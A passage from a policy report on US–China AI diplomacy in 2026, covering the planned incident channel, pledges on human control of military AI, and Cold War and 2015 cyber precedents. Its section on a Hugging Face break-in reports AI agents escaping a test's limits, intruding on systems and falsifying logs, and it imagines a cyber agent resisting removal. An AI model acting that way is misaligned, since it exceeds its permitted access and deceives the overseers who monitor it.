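In a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also mentioned the channel they had agreed on for alerting each other to serious incidents. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

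The agenda had grown since May, when Bessent spoke mainly of keeping models from non-state actors. By late September, Yeni Şafak reported, he was also suggesting that the two sides discuss the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities and autonomous agents that people cannot control. The two governments' public language is now closest on human control, since Xi had raised it at the White House. But the term could cover anything from a nuclear launch to a badly supervised software agent, and officials would have to choose one of these before they could write anything precise.

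Bessent spoke only about the future, saying that the Shenzhen summit "will advance" the dialogue and that the two sides "expect to exchange" practices. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour at a guesthouse in Shenzhen and then had an unplanned lunch. China's readout has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). As at Busan, this was Xi's own appeal rather than something the presidents had agreed on. The sentence still uses the term "AI", almost two months after the White House announced that both leaders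 had agreed to stop using it.

The United States had not published its own account of the meeting by the next day, when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared, so Americans learned about the AI discussion from what officials said afterwards. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's readout mentions human control but not military decisions.

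At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards. He also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), a Chinese state media report that credits CBS News for the remark. He had spoken to Fox News in May about both cooperation and competition. After six months of diplomacy, his officials had a dialogue to run, but Trump still described AI primarily as a race.

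### Has the dialogue met?

No known record shows a working session held under the dialogue's name, but there is little public evidence after 20 November. In his speech on 10 November, Bessent described future exchanges, and China's readout from Shenzhen mentions no session. The two governments may have met without announcing it, or met in the last ten days of November. They may also count the presidents' discussion in Shenzhen as the promised November exchange, since neither September text specifies who must take part.

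The New York talks are the closest thing to a first session of the dialogue. In September both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests that they counted New York as the previous one, although Yeni Şafak described the November talks as inaugural. The known participants in New York were Bessent, Greer, He and Li. The US proposed incident warnings there, and the two governments agreed to create the dialogue. Neither has published technical findings from the talks.

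The Board of Trade, by contrast, held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Trump and Xi had created it in May, the same month they agreed to hold AI talks. The Chinese commerce ministry announced the meeting during the Shenzhen summit and said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon, according to The Straits Times. Trade officials probably managed this partly because their job was easier. They were working with a familiar tool, tariffs, and a figure of $30 billion in goods on each side, while the AI negotiators may still have to agree on what a frontier model is.

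### What to expect in Miami

In September both presidents said they intended to attend each other's summits. Trump has already been to Shenzhen, so Xi's trip to Miami for the G20 comes next. Two unfinished items could bring AI back onto the agenda. One is the promised November exchange, since each president can ask what his officials achieved. The other is an "action plan" for the whole relationship that the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up. Xinhua gives no deadline for the plan and does not say whether it will cover AI.

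A wider G20 agreement on AI risk looks unlikely, because the United States has asked the group not to govern AI, Stan reported. Any progress is more likely to come from the two presidents' own meeting, where AI has to compete for attention with the trade truce, which expires on 10 January, and a new dispute over chips. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI, and that both sides might want to start with something easy to show results.

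The table sets out what each government put on record about AI at the four meetings held so far.

| Meeting | Washington on AI | Beijing on AI | What exists as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | No mention of cooperation | AI in a list of subjects on which Xi saw potential to cooperate | No official talks on AI risks |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | No mention in the fact sheet of 17 May; Trump and Bessent discussed guardrails in interviews | Foreign ministry on 19 May: the leaders agreed to launch an official dialogue | An agreement to talk, followed by the New York talks of 20 September |
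| Washington, 24–25 September 2026 | "SI Dialogue", next exchange by November; incident channel | "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November; incident channel | A dialogue with no confirmed session under its own name; a channel not yet confirmed as working |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | No written account by 20 November; Bessent reported agreement on human involvement in major military decisions | Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for human control of AI | A spoken American account of a military pledge; a general action plan still to be written |

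## What have Trump and Xi promised on AI, and do such promises hold?

By late November 2026, Trump and Xi had reportedly made three promises on AI beyond agreeing to talk about it. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. After they met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, and Trump announced "joint guardrails". Both governments have put the channel in writing, but the other two promises rest on what Trump and Bessent told journalists. American presidents have made similar promises to Moscow and Beijing before, with mixed results.

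### The incident channel

The White House's September fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) largely reprints, has one sentence on the channel. It says the two countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The matching text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives no more detail. American officials were much more exact about trade, listing children's car seats among the Chinese goods that would get better tariff treatment and giving a minimum tonnage for the coal China will buy in 2027 and 2028.

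An official on duty would need far more detail than that one sentence gives. Stan pointed out that the White House had not defined an incident, and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. Before the summit, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security but did not explain how the warnings would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

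Who staffs the channel will largely determine what it can do. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo expected dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety bodies or new regulators, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A president's aide could get a decision in minutes but might not understand a report about a misbehaving software agent. An engineer would, but couldn't stop a military response. Before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted that the two governments would set up a hotline. He warned that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026).

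The line doesn't seem to be working yet. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government is known to have announced its opening since.

### The Moscow hotline

The United States and the Soviet Union settled many more details before they opened their hotline. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum that set out the cable's route and the equipment at each end. They chose a teletype, which prints text, over a telephone. Written messages gave each leader time to think and reduced the risk that an interpreter's mistake would make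 things worse.

The Washington–Moscow hotline was working by the end of August 1963, ten weeks after the signing. Operators then exchanged test messages around the clock so that they would find any fault well before a crisis. By that standard, the US–China AI channel was not yet overdue in November 2026. But Washington and Moscow had started from a technical document, and neither Washington nor Beijing has published anything similar for AI.

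The hotline proved useful during the Six-Day War of June 1967. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it on the first day to say that Moscow wanted the fighting to stop. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent planes toward it. President Lyndon Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline where the planes were going and why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't mistake them for an intervention in the war. An AI incident channel is supposed to serve a similar purpose.

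Washington and Moscow did not define an incident until 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel could therefore start without a full definition of an incident. But in 1967 Johnson and Kosygin both wanted to stay out of the war, and each had an obvious reason to read the other's messages.

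### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. American officials have often struggled to get an answer from Beijing, on these lines and through other channels. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that when Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

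Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. The two countries' defence chiefs did not speak by phone or video until April 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts.

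American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety measure that matters most when relations are worst, but Beijing has often treated contact as part of good relations and withdrawn it to show displeasure. Chinese officers may also be unable to answer until the leadership has decided what to say. In either case, the AI channel would be least reliable in a crisis, when a false alarm would do the most harm.

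Beijing does sometimes answer, however. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Chinese announcement does not specify whether the memorandum will cover AI.

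The AI channel might work better than the defence line if technical staff run it and use it for small matters first. A software fault is less humiliating to discuss than a spy balloon. Triolo told VOA that such a channel could remain useful in tense periods, but would last only if both sides protected sensitive information.

### Would the channel have helped with Hugging Face?

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a good test case because OpenAI has published an account of it. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), its agents carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not learn until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents took part and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

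If the channel had existed then, it would have helped little during the attack. Hugging Face could have reported an intruder but not identified it. Officials in Beijing could read about the break-in in the news from 16 July. The most important fact to share was that the intruder was an American AI system that had escaped the limits of a test, but OpenAI did not establish this until a week after the attack ended.

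OpenAI might not have told the government even then. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary AI accord the White House announced commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but has no power to enforce them.

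Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over its own, but it divides AI oversight among the internet regulator, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning commission and other agencies. A Chinese company could promptly report an incident to one agency, and the official responsible for warning Washington might still not know about it. Triolo therefore argues that both governments need domestic reporting systems before they can agree on when to notify each other.

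Whether Washington would have owed Beijing a warning about the Hugging Face break-in depends on which expert's suggestion for that threshold is used. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which would cover the break-in. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, and the break-in would probably fall short of that. Under Bessent's national security test, officials could have argued either way. The September texts would not have required a warning, because they set up a channel but don't oblige either government to use it.

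The case would have been harder if the agents had broken into a Chinese telecom company instead. Beijing would have seen hundreds of coordinated intrusions coming from the United States, with falsified logs, and could easily have suspected American intelligence. It would have wanted to use the channel to ask whether Washington was responsible. American officials could truthfully have denied ordering an attack, but they could not have explained the intrusions until OpenAI found the cause. The scenario is plausible because Australia later said, according to VOA, that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

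Even an honest answer would help only if the recipient believed it. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Bessent said that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he described as predominantly Chinese (Frudd, 2026, The Epoch Times). But the most famous attack of the year came from American AI agents. Senior officials who assume that the other country's models are to blame may be slow to look for a fault in their own.

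### Human control of military AI

In the same interview, Bessent called the presidents' understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He described it in three ways, saying that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

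The first promise would cover everything down to a drone's choice of route. The other two cover only major actions and don't define "major", so an army could keep both while routinely breaking the first.

Xi's appeal for human control of AI, in the Chinese readout, covers civilian as well as military AI but commits neither government to anything. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the military understanding. The Epoch Times asked the White House for more detail about the agreement but had received no answer when it published Frudd's article.

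Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. China has no obvious reason to want machines starting major operations by themselves, and Beijing is not known to have contradicted Bessent. But if the two governments later disagree about what the presidents said, there is no joint text to settle it.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

The nearest precedent is the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024 on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty, but the two governments' accounts matched on the essential point, and the promise was narrow enough to understand. "Human control" of a decision is also a stricter requirement than having a human "involved" in it.

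It required little of either government. The United States had already said in its 2022 nuclear policy review that it would keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. China's leaders keep tight political control of their nuclear forces and would have had little reason to hand the decision to a machine.

There is no public evidence that either side has broken the 2024 promise, but outsiders would find it very hard to get any. The promise also doesn't cover the systems that warn of an attack. If an AI system mistook a flock of birds for incoming missiles and a president ordered a strike based on that warning, the promise would not have been broken, because a human would still have made the decision.

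The Shenzhen understanding presumably covers nuclear strikes, since they are major military operations by any definition. If so, Trump has in effect renewed Biden's commitment, which may be the most useful thing about the understanding. Bessent said the leaders also discussed nuclear weapons, so officials could have repeated the 2024 wording in a published text, but they don't appear to have done so.

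### What is a "major military operation"?

Bessent's rule, which forbids a machine to start a major operation, plainly covers an opening missile strike or a naval blockade. But a political leader or senior commander would almost certainly give the order for either one anyway, and neither government is known to want a machine to do it.

It is harder to say whether such promises cover a warship's automatic defences. Incoming missiles can leave a crew only seconds to react, so some ships carry guns that find, track and fire at targets without a separate human command for each shot. If one of these systems mistakenly shot down a Chinese patrol plane over the South China Sea, the result could be a major crisis. Bessent's narrower rule would still not apply, because one burst of fire is not a major operation. American officers could also say that a human was involved because a sailor had switched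 the system on.

A cyber agent is an even harder case. An intelligence agency might tell an AI agent to map a rival's power grid and to keep its access if defenders try to remove the agent. If the agent shut down part of the grid while resisting removal, lawyers could disagree about whether an intelligence task was military, and whether the operation began when a person gave the agent its task or when the agent cut the power. The rival government would see a blackout and could not tell whether anyone had ordered it.

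A human can also be involved in a strike but have little control over it, as when an officer approves a list of targets in a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

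Liao wants experts to work out concrete scenarios in which AI errors start or prolong a war. This would be a sensible task for the AI dialogue, because the two sides could discuss hypothetical cases without disclosing how their own weapons work. Meanwhile, Frudd reported that Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Bessent's rule is loose enough to allow this plan.

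### "Joint guardrails"

Trump said at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", after joking that super intelligence might be "too super". He did not say what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

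The remark was a clear change from September, when Trump ended his post about leaving AI as it was with "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice), the Los Angeles Times reported. Even at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, a day or two before he announced the guardrails, he called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said "we have to be careful", VOA reported.

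Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. This suggests he would not accept rules that cost too much. He might therefore reject rules on releasing or training the most powerful models, which could cost American companies a great deal, while shared testing methods would cost much less.

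Neither government is known to have published what the guardrails contain. The Chinese readout does not use the term, but Trump may have been paraphrasing Xi's similar call for coordination on safety risks. He may also have meant the understanding on military AI that Bessent had described that same day. KJZZ treated the guardrails as a new announcement. For now they are only an agreement to agree, which the American government could satisfy with almost anything.

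### The cyber pledge of 2015

The clearest precedent for a joint rule on technology is a commitment that Xi and Barack Obama announced on 25 September 2015. They promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. Both governments published the commitment, set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime and agreed on a hotline for problems in handling requests for help. The package was therefore quite similar to the one on AI in 2026.

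The pledge prohibited stealing a company's designs to help a competitor, but not ordinary spying. For example, it would not have prohibited a recent breach in which suspected Chinese hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office.

Obama had also given Xi a reason to sign. In the weeks before the summit, American officials had signaled that they were preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking. Xi sent his security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington to negotiate, and the United States did not impose the sanctions.

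In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. This was unusually good evidence of whether a diplomatic promise had been kept, because companies like FireEye investigate break-ins for their customers and can compare one year with another. But they can count only the break-ins they find.

The decline in FireEye's figures also began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi spoke, so it is hard to credit the pledge with all of it. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking that May, and the publicity may have made others more cautious. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which probably restrained officers who hacked companies for private profit. Some of the hacking may also have moved from the military to China's civilian intelligence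 service and its contractors, who were harder to detect. If so, hacking fell by less than FireEye measured.

These explanations can all be partly right. The pledge and the threat of sanctions may have kept the number of intrusions low after other causes had reduced it. But compliance was never complete. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies, starting the day after the announcement.

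The pledge lost standing as relations worsened. In March 2018 the office of the US trade representative accused China of still supporting commercial hacking, in the report that Trump used to justify tariffs on Chinese goods later that year. That December, American prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies in many countries, and US officials said that China had broken its 2015 promise. China denied it. The Trump administration had a motive to stress violations because it needed a case for tariffs, but several allied governments also blamed China for the campaign.

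A similar dispute has already arisen over AI. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times. It is unclear whether such copying would break the 2015 pledge, because lawyers could disagree about whether collecting a model's answers is theft.

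### Promises without a text or a check

Written promises can still be broken. Washington and Beijing signed an agreement for their defence telephone line, but China still left American calls unanswered, and it did not meet the exact purchase figures in the 2020 trade agreement. A written text does make a broken promise easier to prove. In 2018 American officials could quote the sentence that they accused China of violating. To make the same accusation about military AI, they would have to quote Bessent, who has given three versions of what was promised.

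A promise is also more likely to affect behaviour when outsiders can observe the results. Private companies could count break-ins after 2015, but nobody outside the two militaries can see how much an officer relied on a machine. The incident channel falls in between, because American officials will know if Beijing fails to answer a call but may not learn of an accident in a Chinese laboratory that Beijing does not report.

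The promises of 1963 and 2024 needed little checking because neither side gained much by breaking them. The 2026 promises are most likely to hold where they, too, match what both governments already want. Both governments will probably keep humans in charge of starting a war, and they may warn each other of an accident that is already public or could be mistaken for an attack. The precedents give much less reason to expect either government to volunteer an embarrassing secret or give up a military advantage because of something the two presidents said in conversation.

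Officials could learn fairly soon how serious both sides are about the channel from regular test messages, like those between Washington and Moscow. The tests would cost almost nothing, and each government would have to name someone to answer them.

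## What does each government want, and who at home can stop a deal?

Trump and Xi can reach an understanding between themselves, but other people have to carry it out. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this kind of diplomacy a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A leader bargains with a foreign government at one level and, at the other, with people at home whose votes, money or work he needs to put the agreement into effect. Putnam called all the agreements those people would approve the leader's "win-set". A deal is possible only if the two leaders' win-sets overlap.

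A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that his legislature would never accept the other side's terms. Putnam noted that a dictator's diplomats find it harder to make this claim believable. He also distinguished leaders who break a promise on purpose from those who can't get it carried out at home, and called the second case involuntary defection. For example, Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it.

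None of the understandings on AI so far is a treaty, so the Senate doesn't have to approve them. They depend instead on the people who would carry them out. An incident warning requires a company to report its accident and an official to pass the report on. An exchange of testing methods requires testers. Looser chip controls would require the US Commerce Department to issue the licences and Congress not to forbid them.

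### What Trump wants

Trump wants above all to keep the American lead in AI. In July 2026, when he confirmed that he would discuss AI with Xi again, he said, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win" (Asia Times, 2026). By November he was also open to "moderate regulations" for safety, as long as they didn't cost too much, but he still opposed any global regulation.

Bessent treats America's lead in AI as the reason for talking. In May he said he did not think the US and China would be discussing AI if China were ahead (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A month later he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

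The lead may be small, however. Bessent himself has put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a Stanford report that found the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on the Arena benchmark in March 2026. Fudan's researchers have a national interest in reporting a narrow gap, but Bessent's estimate also suggests that the gap is small.

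By Bessent's reasoning, Washington would lose interest in talks if the gap closed, just when both countries had models that could do the same harm. The nuclear precedent suggests the opposite, since American and Soviet leaders agreed on their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up.

### Why the Treasury leads

The Treasury took charge of the AI talks partly because David Sacks had left his role as the White House's AI adviser for a part-time advisory council in March 2026. The two countries' trade teams were already discussing AI before the Beijing summit, according to Fudan University. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the obvious person to continue the talks, since he negotiates with Beijing on most other economic subjects.

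Bessent also has a practical interest in AI risk. The Daily Signal reported that after Anthropic announced Mythos, the Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed weaknesses in their software. A finance ministry understands the danger of a criminal attack on the financial system well, which may explain why he first described the talks as a way to keep models from non-state actors.

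The Treasury does not test AI models or license chips. The Commerce Department does both, and it tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Treasury Secretary Bessent has promised to exchange testing methods with Beijing, so he will probably need help from Commerce, whose head he has criticised in public.

### Kratsios's limit on the dialogue

Some of Trump's supporters could have seen the new dialogue with China as a step toward international control of AI. Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, addressed that fear when he warned against a drift toward global governance. He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan.

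Kratsios's statement is less restrictive than it sounds. He was ruling out letting the United Nations or a similar body decide what American companies may build. Officials could still exchange testing methods, run the incident channel or even agree on limits that the two governments check themselves, because none of these requires a global authority.

The administration wants its own standards to spread. Bessent said in May that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach and then "roll those out to the world". So Washington seems to object less to common rules than to sharing control over them. That same week, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks the United States defined alone, according to aisafetychina.

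In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) urges American officials to doubt that guardrails they can't enforce or verify will constrain China. Demanding verification is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's position, because verification usually needs inspectors with rights in both countries. Trump would have to persuade his supporters that letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres was not foreign control.

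### Bessent against Lutnick

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, disagrees with Bessent about how much American technology China should get. Bessent wants to restrict access to protect the American lead. Lutnick believes sales could give Washington leverage by making China dependent on American suppliers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsweek Reports Rift in Trump Administration Over Nvidia Chip Sales to China* (2026).

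They fell out publicly over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says there is no evidence that it did.

On 13 November Bessent said that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US trade representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign companies that face extra restrictions on receiving American technology. "Commerce has the pen," he added, according to Catalini and Rugaber, in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*, found that Commerce had added no companies to the list in more than a year. Their sources also said that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed in the White House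 two days after the midterm elections. The Commerce Department denies that the confrontation happened.

Trump has avoided choosing between Bessent and Lutnick. He told reporters on 16 November that one of them wanted to be friendly with China while the other wanted a "blow-up", and that he understood both. He defended Lutnick's delay as a way to avoid a clash with Beijing and ruled out firing him, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. The same day, Commerce published the rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, as the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*. McGuire, quoted in Prensa Libre's *La crisis de Nvidia pone al descubierto la creciente división* (2026), thought the rule's unusual wording suggested that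 others had pushed a reluctant Commerce to finish it.

The Jerusalem Post also cites a Washington Post report that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue more chip restrictions, and that Lutnick had resisted because he feared a trade war. If the report is true, Beijing has reason to wonder how closely Trump's cabinet follows his instructions, and a promise to loosen controls could also stall in Washington.

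The dispute also puts Bessent in an odd position with Beijing, because he leads the AI talks while his department helped write a rule that China's foreign ministry called economic coercion. He told CNBC after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, Rediff reported. Lutnick is more accommodating than Bessent on chips but has no known role in the AI talks.

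Chinese officials have noticed the split and see it as a reason to stay close to Trump himself, according to The Straits Times. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in the same newspaper that Xi's team needed to "negotiate night and day" with the friendlier members of Trump's team before the Miami summit.

### Congress after the midterms

The Democrats won the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. They can hold hearings, demand documents and refuse funding, but Trump keeps broad authority over foreign policy. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Beijing would face more uncertainty, "but that uncertainty is not unlimited".

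Congress has already begun investigating. Two senior Democrats, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal, demanded that Lutnick preserve records of Nvidia export decisions, and Republican committee chairmen asked a Commerce official and Huang to appear before them. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. The G20 summit opens in Miami four days later, according to the newsletter Trade War. If Trump offered Xi better access to chips there, he would do so soon after senators had questioned Lutnick.

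Congress could also write chip controls into law, which would take the decision away from Lutnick and Trump. Harding notes that members are considering several bills to limit sales of high-end chips and close smuggling loopholes. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced the MATCH Act, which aims to align allies' controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. Trump could veto such bills, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. But members can attach them to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto.

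Both parties have members who would vote for them. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, has called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group expects Democrats to take a tougher line on export controls too (The Straits Times, *Will Trump take a tougher stance on China after his election setback?*, 2026).

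Congress has less power over an agreement limited to safety, because officials don't need a vote to compare testing methods or answer a call from Beijing. It could still cut off funding, as it did in 2011 when it barred NASA from bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance. A similar rule for government AI testers would end most technical exchange.

Congress could also make a safety deal easier to carry out. Democrats named AI regulation among their priorities after the election, according to CGTN's *Midterm power shift sets up new policy battles in US Congress* (2026). If they passed a law requiring companies to report serious incidents, American officials would know much sooner what to tell Beijing, but Trump would have to sign it.

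In the same Straits Times article, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS said he expects Democratic control to make it harder for Trump to offer concessions or carry out what he has negotiated. He said Beijing would ask for clearer schedules and judge new promises by Trump's ability to deliver them. Putnam calls this kind of failure to deliver "involuntary defection". A hostile Congress might give Trump a credible excuse to refuse Xi's requests for chips, but it would also make Xi doubt Trump's offers.

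### The AI companies

In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies asked for the industry to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat.

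Trump can't easily argue that safety measures would cripple American companies when some of their leaders are asking for restraint. The companies would also have to supply most of the testing methods and incident reports, so their consent matters. But the leaders' call for restraint did not persuade either government to slow down, and it may be partly self-interested, since a leading company loses little if all its competitors slow down too.

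The companies also disagree about what Washington should concede for a deal. According to Fudan University, Anthropic argued in a report published during the Beijing summit that Chinese developers could come within months of American models by using loopholes in the chip controls, among other methods. Anthropic would therefore probably welcome an agreement on safety but oppose one that gave China more chips.

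Nvidia has the opposite interest. The Fudan article cites an estimate that China's share of Nvidia's revenue has fallen from more than 20% to about 5%. Nvidia had unusual access because Huang attended Trump and Xi's meetings in Beijing and Washington. His resignation has probably reduced the company's influence. An agreement limited to testing and warnings would avoid this dispute because it would not affect chip sales.

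### What Beijing asks for

Chinese officials repeatedly ask for human control of AI and for rules that apply beyond the two countries. On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). That proposal is close to what Kratsios had rejected a month earlier. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, made a more modest appeal before the May summit, speaking of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off, aisafetychina reported.

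Some Chinese commentators think China's real aim is technology. Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, predicted before the September talks that they would produce only "toothless" clauses. He said China truly cared about access to technology and easier export controls, and Washington would compromise on neither, according to Asia Times. McGuire suspects the same motive but reaches the opposite conclusion about who is at fault.

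Beijing's behaviour only partly supports them. China agreed to discuss AI in New York without export controls on the agenda. In November its foreign ministry threatened "necessary measures" against the new chip rule, but two days later Xi still asked Trump for closer coordination on AI safety. Beijing plainly wants the controls loosened, but it hasn't made this a condition for talks. It might do so if Washington asked for a bigger concession than talks.

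China may also have less to lose than the United States from limits on the largest models. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's advantage lay in its factories and its many uses for AI, not in building the largest model. If the leadership agrees, it would see rules that slowed the spread of AI through industry as more harmful to China than a cap on training. But Zhu was speaking about business, and no Chinese official has offered such a cap.

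### Who would lead for China

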